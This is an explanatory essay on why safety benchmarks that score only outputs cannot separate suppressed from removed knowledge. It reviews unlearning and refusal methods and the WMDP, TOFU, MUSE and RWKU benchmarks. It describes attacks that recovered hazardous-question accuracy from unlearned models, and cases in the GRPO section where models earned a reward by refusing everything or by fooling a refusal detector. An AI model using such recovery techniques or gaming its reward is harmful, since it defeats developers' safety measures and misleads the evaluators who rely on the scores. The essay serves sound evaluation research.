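# Why output-level safety benchmarks certify suppression as success

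## How a safety benchmark scores a model, and what suppression and removal mean

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule for turning a language model's responses into a score. It may measure how many questions on dangerous subjects the model answers correctly, how toxic its text is, or how often it refuses harmful requests. These benchmarks are output-level because they score only what the model writes, or the probabilities it gives to possible answers, on those prompts. Developers and researchers commonly take a better score after a change to the model as a sign that the change made it safer.

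A developer can get the same better score by removing dangerous knowledge from a model or by leaving it in and stopping the model from showing it. The difference matters most for machine unlearning, a family of methods for making a trained model lose chosen knowledge. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, date the policy interest in unlearning to about 2016 and to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Safety researchers later took up the idea for another purpose. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that an unlearned model stays safe even when a user gets round its refusals, because the hazardous knowledge is no longer there to extract. That argument holds only if the knowledge is gone, and a low score on a test of it is weak evidence that it is.

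### From weights to a score

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. A prompt is the text that a user or tester enters. Each layer of the model processes the prompt by computing a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Activations exist only while the model processes a prompt, so any knowledge that lasts from one prompt to the next must be stored in the weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training a finished model further on a smaller body of text.

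To score a four-option question, the tester puts the question and its options, lettered A to D, into the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters as the next piece of text. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. The benchmark score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and guessing gives 25%. Li and colleagues used this method to score WMDP, their set of questions standing in for hazardous knowledge. They used a standard testing program to fix the prompt wording, since language models are sensitive to it.

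This rule does not measure how strongly the model prefers the right letter or what it would write if left to answer freely. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.97 gets the same mark as one that gives it 0.26 with the other three just below. A model that refuses every question on a subject when answering freely may still rank the right letter first when the tester looks only at the four letters, so refusal does not imply low accuracy. If the right letters are evenly spread, a score far below 25% over many questions does not indicate ignorance, because a model needs information about which letter is right to avoid it that reliably.

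### The methods that recur

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, the material that the method should remove, making that text less probable. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes gradient ascent as notoriously unstable at scale and liable to damage unrelated abilities. Researchers therefore often combine it with ordinary training on a retain set, the material the model should still know.

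Negative preference optimization (NPO) derives from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses so that it favours the one people preferred. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) drops the preferred responses and uses answers from the forget set as the rejected ones, which lowers their probability. According to Lizzo and Heck, the model's general abilities collapse much more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent.

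Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's activations instead of its answers. It pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction on hazardous text, and keeps them close to the original model's on harmless text. DPO can also train refusals, using pairs in which the developer marks a refusal as the preferred response and the target answer as the rejected one.

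Researchers disagree on how to class these methods. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, treats gradient ascent as typical of the methods intended to achieve removal. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", classes gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood. Suppression is the more cautious label and fits the mathematics better. Each of the four methods optimises either the probability of certain text or the activations on it. None of their objectives contains a term for whether the knowledge survives elsewhere in the weights, so removal, if it happened, would be a by-product.

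### Suppression, removal and two formal standards

Suppression means that the behaviour or knowledge no longer appears under the test's prompts, but someone can still recover it from the model. Removal means that the model no longer holds it, so getting it from the model is no easier than getting it from one that never had it. The definition needs this comparison because anyone with enough data can teach a model a new fact, so no model could meet the condition that nobody can make it produce that fact.

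*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) gave an early example of the difference between suppression and removal. Suppose the owner of a network that recognises handwritten digits wants it to forget the digit 9. If the owner deletes the output for 9, the network will give every picture of a 9 some label from 0 to 8. But it may still contain everything it had learned about 9s, because the owner deleted only the output.

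Two formal standards make removal exact. The retraining standard compares the unlearned model with a never-trained model, one that a developer trains from scratch without the forget set. Call the full training data D, the forget set F, and the remainder R. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so the same data yield a whole distribution of possible models. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning as the case in which the unlearned models have the same distribution of weights as models trained on R alone. Large models rarely allow this, and a common relaxation borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models it requires

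Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical and nobody could tell from the model which procedure produced it. As the two numbers grow, the promise weakens. Yoon and colleagues also allow the distance to be one between behaviours instead of weights. That is a much weaker demand if the behaviours in question come from a fixed list of prompts, since suppression can then meet it.

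The information standard needs no retrained model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, who went on to test several methods by retraining, ask whether the weights depend on the answer at all. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if and only if

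I(U(θ);Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Imagine many training runs, half on a corpus in which the year is 1948 and half on one in which it is 1949. After successful unlearning the weights may differ from run to run by chance, but nothing in them may differ because of the year. If an analyst could sort the models into their two groups without error, the weights would still carry one full bit, which is all there is to know about a question with two equally likely answers.

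Deeb and Roger restrict the standard to facts that nobody could practically guess. A model with a rough sense of history can rule out that the organization is a million years old, and deleting a single date would not change that. The restriction limits the standard's use for safety, because a capable model may be able to work out some hazardous facts from ordinary science.

Golatkar and colleagues connect the two standards by proving a limit on the information that any "readout function", meaning any computation an attacker might run on the weights, can yield about an attribute of the forget set. The limit is a divergence, the average difference between what the readout returns for the edited network and what it returns for a reference network that never saw the data. If no readout can distinguish the two networks, the information is zero. But a network can reveal nothing about the attribute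 without matching the reference. For example, a developer who overwrites every weight with a constant removes all information about the year, along with everything else the model could do. The standards also differ when the retain set contains the same fact. A model retrained without the forget set then still contains the fact, so it meets the retraining standard but not the information standard.

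That last case is common in safety work. As Yoon and colleagues point out, WMDP does not specify which training data to delete, so someone must choose a forget set before the retraining standard can be applied. Bogen and colleagues show why this choice is difficult. Deleting particular telephone numbers from the training data does not stop a model from composing one of them from its general knowledge of numbers, while deleting everything related to a subject removes far more than intended.

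In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) propose certifying a model's outputs, for example with a statistical bound on how often it emits harmful content, instead of comparing the model with a retrained one. They argue that closeness in weights does not guarantee similar behaviour. In the model f(x) = a·b·x, changing b by δ changes the output by a·δ·x, which can be arbitrarily large if a is large. They add that an owner can forge a training record that appears to prove certain data wasn't used, and that a retrained model can itself produce unwanted output, such as copyrighted material it never saw.

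The objection about distances applies to approximate versions of the retraining standard but not to exact equality, and the objection about forgery concerns how an owner proves deletion to others. They are right that retrained models can still produce unwanted output, so removing data is not enough to ensure safe behaviour, but this does not show that safe behaviour on a test is evidence of removal. Their main guarantee also assumes that later inputs are statistically similar to the calibration data, and a hostile user has good reason to choose inputs that are not.

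### Why one score fits many models

A benchmark score alone cannot establish that knowledge has been removed from a model. Suppose the benchmark consists of prompts x₁ to xₙ, and write f_θ(x) for the output of a model with weights θ on prompt x. The score depends only on f_θ(x₁), …, f_θ(xₙ), so any two settings of the weights that produce the same n outputs receive the same score, however much they differ otherwise. Since a large model has billions of weights and a multiple-choice test records only one letter per question, a great many settings will produce the same outputs. These may include models that hold the knowledge as well as models that do not, and the score cannot distinguish between them.

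Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, put the point in terms of information. Infinitely many networks, they note, could share the same input-output behaviour. Because outputs are computed from weights, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; outputs on the test) ≤ I(Y; weights).

A model that answers correctly well above chance must have the knowledge in its weights or be able to derive it, so a high score is good evidence that the knowledge is present. A score at chance, however, is compatible with any amount of knowledge in the weights. Output-level benchmarks are therefore much better at detecting dangerous knowledge than at certifying its absence, and crediting an unlearning method for a low score means using them to certify absence.

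Two models are asked what year the World Health Organization was founded, and both reply "I don't know." The first learned the date, and a developer then trained it to give that reply to questions about the organization. The second was never trained on the date. A benchmark that counts correct answers gives both models zero. If the founding year in the first model's training data differed between two imagined runs, its replies would be the same in both and carry no information about the year, while its weights could still carry the full bit that distinguishes the two years. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, on their own benchmark, an unlearned model might retain hazardous knowledge and refuse to answer, so they supplemented the accuracy score with a reading of the model's activations.

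A different question might easily separate the two models in this example, but other pairs of models agree on practically everything a tester could ask about the subject and still differ inside. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a counterpart on the English text only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the measured difference approached zero. By the usual criterion this is ideal unlearning. But when they trained both models on Korean for another 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model regained the language significantly faster than the English-only model learned it, at every learning rate they tried. The same happened with models that were meant to forget multiplication and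 division but keep addition and subtraction.

As a control, Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. Both imitators had the same teacher and the same target, so the head start of the one that began as a bilingual model must have come from its starting weights. The models were small and built for the experiment. The difference in outputs also approached zero without reaching it, so the outputs may have kept a trace of Korean, too faint for any benchmark that counts right answers to detect.

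*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested whether 12 major unlearning methods for image classifiers remove knowledge or only suppress it. The researchers located internal features specific to the class each network was supposed to forget, then strengthened them while the network was running. With most of the methods, the network regained much of its ability to recognise the class. This result does not carry over directly to language models, because image classifiers choose from a short list of labels and a language model's knowledge is harder to trace to a few features.

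## Accuracy drops on hazard question sets

The usual evidence that an unlearning method has made a language model safer is a drop in the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects. Li and colleagues published one such question set, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), together with the RMU unlearning method. They built it carefully and ran several checks beyond the accuracy score. Other researchers later tried to recover the knowledge from a publicly available RMU model, so WMDP allows an unusually direct comparison between a low score and what the model still knows.

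### The questions and their screening

WMDP contains 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cost over $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first created threat models describing the steps someone might take to develop a biological, chemical or cyber weapon, then wrote questions on knowledge that person would need. The biology topics include dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons and published research on making existing pathogens more dangerous. About five in eight of the cybersecurity questions (1,242 of 1,987) concern finding weaknesses in software and preparing attacks on them, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest part of a cyberattack.

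A public test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. The team therefore avoided the most dangerous facts and asked about knowledge close to them, such as the background research a dangerous project would depend on. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and the team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Outside lawyers helped the team assess the whole set against US export controls.

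Because of this screening, WMDP relies on the assumptions that accuracy on a question reflects knowledge of the subject, and that knowledge of the public questions goes together with knowledge of the more dangerous material the team left out. Li and colleagues tested the second assumption directly with 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld during screening as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights, answered these questions about as accurately as the public ones, both before and after they applied RMU.

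With only 122 questions, each accuracy figure has a calculated standard error of about four percentage points, so the match is approximate. It is still useful evidence that RMU's effect extends beyond the published questions. But a model that suppressed everything it knew about the subject would also do equally badly on both sets.

### The check on general ability

A method could also lower WMDP accuracy by making the model worse at everything. To check for this, Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to college biology, along with a test of conversation. RMU did well on this check. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. SCRUB, an older unlearning method they adapted for comparison, left biology accuracy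 at 43.8% and cut MMLU accuracy to 51.2%. RMU gave similar results on two larger models. On Yi-34B, biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU accuracy fell by two points.

They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of ordinary chemical knowledge. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the chemistry questions was 45.8% both before and after RMU. This control shows that RMU did not simply stop the model from answering every kind of hazardous-looking multiple-choice question.

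MMLU averages accuracy over 57 subjects, so a large loss in one barely changes the score. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy on subjects close to the target fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology, from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security, and by about five points in college biology. The virology score is about what guessing would give. Li and colleagues reported these losses and said that RMU unlearns too much. A nearly unchanged MMLU score therefore shows that the model still works in general, but it is weak evidence that a method has separated dangerous knowledge from related harmless knowledge.

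### What the benchmark's authors claimed

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. This inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained to do badly on these subjects, because it would ordinarily answer correctly if it had the knowledge. The inference is much weaker once a developer applies a method designed to lower the score.

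The team did look for knowledge that the score might not reflect. They trained probes, small classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's activations, but on the RMU models the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a request. GCG succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but failed against the RMU version after 2,500. That experiment used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, and the team described it as qualitative.

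From the probes they concluded that RMU does more than hide information superficially. Yet they also observed that RMU changes only three layers, and that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They followed this up by fine-tuning an unlearned model, Mistral-7B, on the cybersecurity forget set. Its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered. (The experiment used the first release of the benchmark and of the unlearning method.)

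This recovery was compatible with RMU's intended use. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep the weights private and let customers reach the model only through a service. Customers can send prompts and may be able to request fine-tuning, but the company can apply RMU after any fine-tuning, just before it makes the model available, so an attacker never gets to retrain the unlearned model. Li and colleagues stated that RMU does not solve relearning in models whose weights are public. Later recovery results therefore count against their broader claim that unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge, but much less against RMU as a protection for models behind a service.

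### Refusal training gets the lowest score

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning differs from training a model to refuse. They compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B: the publicly available RMU model, one they made with NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and one they trained to refuse with DPO. The DPO model served as a baseline because nobody claims that refusal training removes knowledge.

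Under WMDP's usual scoring rule, the original model got 64.4% of the biology questions right. The RMU model got 29.9%, the NPO model got 29.5%, and the DPO model, which was trained to refuse, got 27.9%. If lower accuracy means better forgetting, the DPO model forgot the most.

The two-point gap between DPO and RMU is too small to mean much. With 1,273 questions, a simple calculation that treats the scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for the difference. The safer conclusion is that the benchmark did not distinguish between the three, which is a serious problem because one of them was a refusal baseline.

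Refusal does not by itself lower accuracy under this rule, so the DPO model's score is probably due to its training data. The researchers used an OpenAI model to turn documents from the WMDP collections into four-option questions. For the hazardous ones, DPO's preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals, and its rejected response was the correct option, beginning with its letter. Training thus lowered the probability of the correct letter after a four-option question. WMDP scores a model by comparing the probabilities of the letters, so the model's accuracy can drop even if it retains the fact.

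Their results on other subjects support this explanation. They trained separate DPO models on biology and on cybersecurity. On the cybersecurity questions, the cybersecurity model scored 33.7% and the biology model 33.5%, compared with 42.6% for the original. It seems unlikely that biology training deleted as much knowledge of hacking as cybersecurity training did. The biology model also scored only 28.6% on chemistry, far below the 45.8% that Li and colleagues measured for the original Zephyr-7B. A habit of avoiding right answers to questions that look hazardous would produce this pattern, although some general damage probably contributed, since the model's MMLU score had fallen by about nine points. The cybersecurity model still scored 57.0% on biology, so the effect was not equal in both directions.

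The low scores also depended on the format of the question. Chat models normally receive messages in a template, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the model's. Łucki and colleagues found that an early DPO model, trained only with this template, scored 28.7% with it and 46.8% without it. Anyone who tested that model only with the template would have reported that it had forgotten nearly everything. To fix this, the researchers used the template on half the training samples, after which DPO accuracy was low in both formats.

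### Five samples change the ranking

Łucki and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was still there by trying to recover it. They counted unlearning as a failure if anyone could regain substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them with data that contains little or no information about the target knowledge. To see how quickly the knowledge returned, they also fine-tuned each model on five samples from the forget set. Accuracy rose to 62.4% for RMU, 47.4% for NPO and 57.3% for DPO.

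The share of the original drop that came back is

(accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning).

For RMU this is (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or about 94%. The same calculation gives about 51% for NPO and 81% for DPO. RMU had scored much like the others, but it lost almost all of its effect and held up less well than refusal training.

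The table gives these figures and the results of the other recovery tests. All accuracies are for the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the answer from an earlier layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adding optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
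| Removing selected directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Share of the drop that five samples restored (arithmetic) | 94% | 51% | 81% |

DPO has the lowest accuracy under ordinary scoring, RMU has the lowest when the tester reads answers from an earlier layer, and NPO has the lowest after fine-tuning. Since lower accuracy is taken as a sign of forgetting, a developer who ran only one of these tests could have picked any of the three methods as the best, depending on the test. RMU's strong result on the earlier-layer reading agrees with the probe results that Li and colleagues reported, so those results are not in dispute. But knowledge that is hard to read from a model's activations with one method can still be restored by a few steps of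 training.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the models most of the answers they gained. Forget-set samples do contain hazardous material, so improvement after training on them cannot by itself prove that the knowledge was already there. But the RMU model's gain of 32.5 points works out to about 414 more correct answers, and the five scientific abstracts it was trained on cannot have contained more than a few of them. The ten retain-set samples are stronger evidence, since the retain set excludes the hazardous topics by design. They restored nearly as much accuracy as the five forget-set samples in the RMU and DPO models, and more in the NPO model. Deleting weights also raised accuracy by at least ten points in every model, and it is difficult to explain how deletion could add facts about biology.

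Comparisons between methods are less reliable here than comparisons within each method. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on scientific text but the other two on four-option questions, and their five-sample figures are the best results they obtained. They also did not test how quickly a model that had never been trained on the knowledge would improve. These limits make the exact order of the methods uncertain, but they do not plausibly explain hundreds of correct answers without knowledge the model already had.

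The NPO model resisted most of the tests better than the others, and Łucki and colleagues suggest that it shows signs of "deep unlearning". It had also lost more general ability than the RMU model. MMLU accuracy was 58.1% for the original, 57.1% for RMU, 52.1% for NPO and 49.7% for DPO. But when the researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 retain-set samples, all three unlearned models recovered fully. The 51% figure for NPO therefore measures how much knowledge came back after a very small effort, and does not show that half of it was gone.

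Recovery by fine-tuning did not reduce general ability. After fine-tuning on the five samples, MMLU accuracy was 58.0% for RMU, 53.3% for NPO and 51.2% for DPO, each slightly higher than before. Some of the other tests did reduce general ability. For example, removing directions from the NPO model's activations cut its MMLU accuracy from 52.1% to 45.6%.

On the cybersecurity questions, the same kind of recovery test broke the NPO model. Its accuracy was 23.4% on cybersecurity and 25.6% on MMLU, so it was guessing on both. A failed recovery test is informative only if the model still works afterwards. Without the MMLU score, the 23.4% might have been mistaken for proof that the knowledge was gone. When the researchers intervened at a single layer instead, accuracy was 35.0% on cybersecurity and 55.4% on MMLU.

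The cybersecurity results otherwise resemble the biology ones. Five forget-set samples raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.7% for RMU, from 32.7% to 40.0% for NPO and from 33.5% to 40.0% for DPO. The original model scored only 42.6%, so the initial drops were small, and Łucki and colleagues warn that these figures are more volatile.

A model can also recover its accuracy without becoming useful to an attacker. Once RMU detects a hazardous concept in a prompt, it distorts the activations for the rest of that prompt, and the model writes gibberish. Some optimised texts made the RMU model respond normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Others restored most of its multiple-choice accuracy, but the model still couldn't hold a conversation. The results are strong evidence that the weights still held the knowledge, but weaker evidence about how much practical help the recovered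 model would give.

### What four benchmarks measure

Researchers report progress in unlearning on several benchmarks, including WMDP. In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues examine four of these benchmarks and ask what each score would establish. They look especially at whether the score compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set.

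TOFU, a benchmark built on fictional information, compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. It specifies a forget set and measures the probability each model assigns to the correct answer relative to wrong ones, then uses a statistical test to compare the two distributions of these ratios. A method does well by matching the retrained model, which pushing the correct answer's probability as low as possible would not achieve. But Yoon and colleagues point to papers from 2025 that used TOFU without the retrained model and judged forgetting by whether the answer failed to appear, which is a different measurement.

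MUSE scores models in six ways but is inconsistent about comparing distributions. Its privacy measure tests whether an attacker can tell which texts were in the training data, and compares the result with that of a retrained model. For memorised passages and facts, it uses ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's output. Here MUSE treats lower scores as better and does not compare distributions.

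RWKU covers real-world knowledge, such as facts about well-known people. Its prompts are the most varied of the four and include fill-in-the-blank questions and deliberate attempts to extract the answer, but it has no retrained model for reference. Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how robustly a model suppresses knowledge. They also classify WMDP under capability suppression, because it measures how far accuracy falls in dangerous fields.

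Without a reference model for comparison, a benchmark can score refusal above actual forgetting. Suppose a developer retrains a model without a particular book. The model may still give partly correct answers about the book, from general knowledge or from reviews elsewhere in the data, so its answers share some words with the reference answers. Refusals share almost none. If a lower ROUGE score counts as better forgetting, a model that refuses every question about the book beats the one that never saw it. Yoon and colleagues argue that methods designed to block answers have a structural advantage under such scores, because they optimise what the benchmark measures. Researchers who compete on the benchmark will tend to develop better ways of blocking answers.

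They make this argument mainly from the design of the benchmarks and from examples, and do not count how many papers score models this way. The DPO result fits their account closely, since training lowered the probability of the correct letter and DPO had the lowest WMDP accuracy of the three methods. ECO, which Łucki and colleagues left out of their experiments, is an even clearer case. It uses a separate classifier to detect prompts about the forbidden subject and adds noise to them before they reach the model, whose weights do not change. Yet Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that ECO had state-of-the-art results on WMDP, better than those of the methods they tested. ECO's developers assumed that users had no direct access to the model, and a filter may work well in that setting. But its score shows that a method can lead on WMDP while leaving the hazardous knowledge intact.

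Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping a model from answering is often enough, for example when a company only needs to control its product's output, but they object to treating that as removal. They also consider a harder case, in which a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions without permission and must later make it unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in the stolen set and score perfectly on a test of those problems, but it might still be better at mathematics in general because of them. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, so testing only the stolen problems would miss the most valuable thing the model had gained.

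A common reply is that retraining a large model just to obtain a reference costs far too much. Yoon and colleagues agree that it is often impractical, but say researchers should then either use the best available substitute and say so, or claim only that the model no longer discloses the information. This seems right for WMDP. The benchmark has no defined forget set, but it can still be useful for safety, where the aim is to remove a capability whatever data it came from.

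### When the score becomes the target

The methods so far have had their own objectives, and researchers have applied the benchmark afterwards. Reinforcement learning can train a model directly on a score for its answers. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used this approach in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* to study how the choice of score affects what a model learns. They say that evaluations of unlearning usually have two goals, suppressing the target knowledge and preserving ability elsewhere, so the scoring practice that Yoon and colleagues criticise is still in use.

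The researchers used a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a reward rule scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, using prompts derived from RWKU. They trained each model to forget a single target, such as a particular person, and repeated this for ten targets.

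They compared four rewards. A lexical reward favoured answers that contained no words or phrases from a list associated with the target. An anti-refusal reward used the same list but also penalised refusals. A rubric reward used another language model to judge whether an answer was useful on the broader topic without revealing anything specific to the target. The fourth reward favoured refusals, as a contrast. All four scored outputs, though none was the RWKU score itself.

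After training, the researchers tested the models on RWKU and audited their answers to held-out prompts. A separate language model labelled each answer for several properties, including whether it leaked the target's information in paraphrased form and whether it refused or avoided the question. For the 3-billion-parameter models, all four rewards reduced overlap with the correct answers on RWKU, so by that measure they all produced forgetting.

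The audit found very different behaviour behind those reductions. With the refusal reward, the median model refused or avoided every held-back question and leaked nothing, and its RWKU overlap fell by 0.261. With the lexical reward, overlap fell further, by 0.316, yet the median model leaked the target's information in about a third of its answers. With the anti-refusal reward, overlap fell by 0.217 and 45% of answers leaked. So the model that leaked nothing scored worse on RWKU than one that leaked regularly. Conversely, for some targets RWKU barely changed even though the model's answers to the held-back questions had changed a great deal.

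The rubric reward gave the best combination of helpfulness and low leakage. At every model size, at least 98% of the median model's answers were helpful on the broad topic and under 4% leaked. The auditor also marked most of the answers as avoiding the question, but this label covered any answer that steered away from the target, which the reward encouraged. The audit is evidence that the rubric reward produced better behaviour, but it covered only what the models wrote, so it does not show whether the facts remained in the weights. Balbastre and colleagues present their results as evidence about rewards for behaviour and do not claim that any reward captures the whole aim of unlearning.

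These results also depended on preparing the models first. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. The larger untreated models nearly always gave specific answers about the target, so a group of sampled answers often contained nothing better to reward. With the rubric reward, training succeeded for five of the smallest untreated models, two of those with 1.5 billion weights, one with 3 billion and none with 7 billion. The researchers therefore used ordinary fine-tuning to make broad answers more likely before GRPO. That preparation alone did not produce forgetting, since the models still leaked in more than half of their answers.

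Several models earned the reward without doing what the researchers intended. Under the lexical reward, models of the two smaller sizes learned to refuse or avoid almost everything, because such responses contain no forbidden words. The 7-billion-weight models kept answering and leaked in half their answers, and the researchers note that paraphrases can get past a fixed list of words. When the reward penalised refusals, some models without the preparatory fine-tuning produced general statements about AI policy, which the refusal detector did not classify as refusals. When the reward favoured refusals, some of the largest models produced short fragments related to the target, which the detector misclassified as refusals.

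## Toxicity scores and refusal rates under ordinary prompts

WMDP and similar question sets test what a model knows. Other safety benchmarks score a model's free-form responses, usually by how toxic they are or how often they refuse a request. Developers can improve both scores with DPO. The same method produced the refusal-trained model that had the lowest WMDP accuracy in the comparison by Łucki and colleagues. For toxicity, researchers have also compared models' weights and activations before and after DPO, so we can check what changes inside a model when its score improves.

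### Scoring toxic text

A toxicity benchmark needs prompts that tend to lead to toxic text and a way to score what the model writes. RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Samuel Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, contains unfinished text for a model to continue. Its "challenge" subset contains 1,199 prompts that draw extremely toxic continuations from language models. A classifier, a separate program trained to recognise toxic text, gives each continuation a score between 0 and 1, and the average is the model's toxicity score.

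In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used the challenge prompts to study GPT-2 medium, a small early language model with 24 layers. Its text scored 0.453 on Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran the same model on the same prompts, and its text scored 0.545 on a different classifier, Detoxify. Toxicity scores from different classifiers are therefore not comparable, and only changes under one classifier mean much. Classifiers also make systematic mistakes. Hasan and Biswas (2026) note in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that they often treat words for identity groups as harmful in themselves.

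The score also depends only on the text the model wrote. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the prompt is "So I'm starting to think she's full of". The original GPT-2 ranked an expletive as the most probable next word and continued with it. After DPO, the most probable word was "it" and the continuation was harmless, but the expletive still ranked third. If the tester always takes the most probable word, that drop is enough to keep the expletive out of the scored text. A user who lets the model choose among probable words would still see it sometimes.

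### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train GPT-2 on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 while the researchers steered it towards toxic text. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. By then, the toxicity score of its outputs on the challenge prompts had fallen by more than half, from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had risen only from 21.7 to 23.3.

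The researchers then looked for the source of the toxic words in the model's MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which are one of the two main parts of each layer. Each block in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has two lists of numbers in the weights, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. If x is the list of activations entering the block, the block's output is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ,

where σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into something close to zero. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to x. The value determines what the neuron adds to the activations that later layers use, which makes some words more probable and others less.

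To find neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched for neurons whose values pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. The neurons they list mostly promote expletives, insults and sexual terms. When they subtracted one of these values from the activations in the last layer of the original model, the toxicity score fell to 0.305, so the direction influences what the model writes.

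DPO barely changed these toxic neurons. The researchers compared the weights before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and found values above 0.99 throughout the model. But the toxic neurons responded less strongly after training, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, and the shifted x matched the toxic keys less well. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass the toxic neurons.

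They tested this by trying to undo the training. They multiplied the keys of the seven neurons that best matched the probe by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, just above its level before DPO, and perplexity did not get worse. This is good evidence that the trained model retained the ability to produce toxic text. The researchers added no toxic examples and changed only seven of more than 98,000 keys, so the edit is very unlikely to have created that ability.

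This result is weaker evidence about how DPO had lowered the score. Lee and colleagues say the scaling enlarges the region of activations to which a toxic neuron responds. But they define this region as the set of inputs for which kᵢ · x is positive, and multiplying kᵢ by ten cannot change the sign. The direct effect is that the neuron responds about ten times as strongly to inputs it already responded to. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, amplified toxic neurons tenfold in a Qwen3 model they had not detoxified, and its toxicity also rose quickly. Lee and colleagues' edit may therefore have overpowered the effect of DPO without reversing it, and the close match between 0.458 and 0.453 may be a coincidence.

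### Toxic neurons explain a small part of the drop

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested the explanation that DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons. They changed only these neurons in the original model, setting each one's activation to its average after DPO. If the explanation is right, this should produce most of the drop in toxicity that DPO does.

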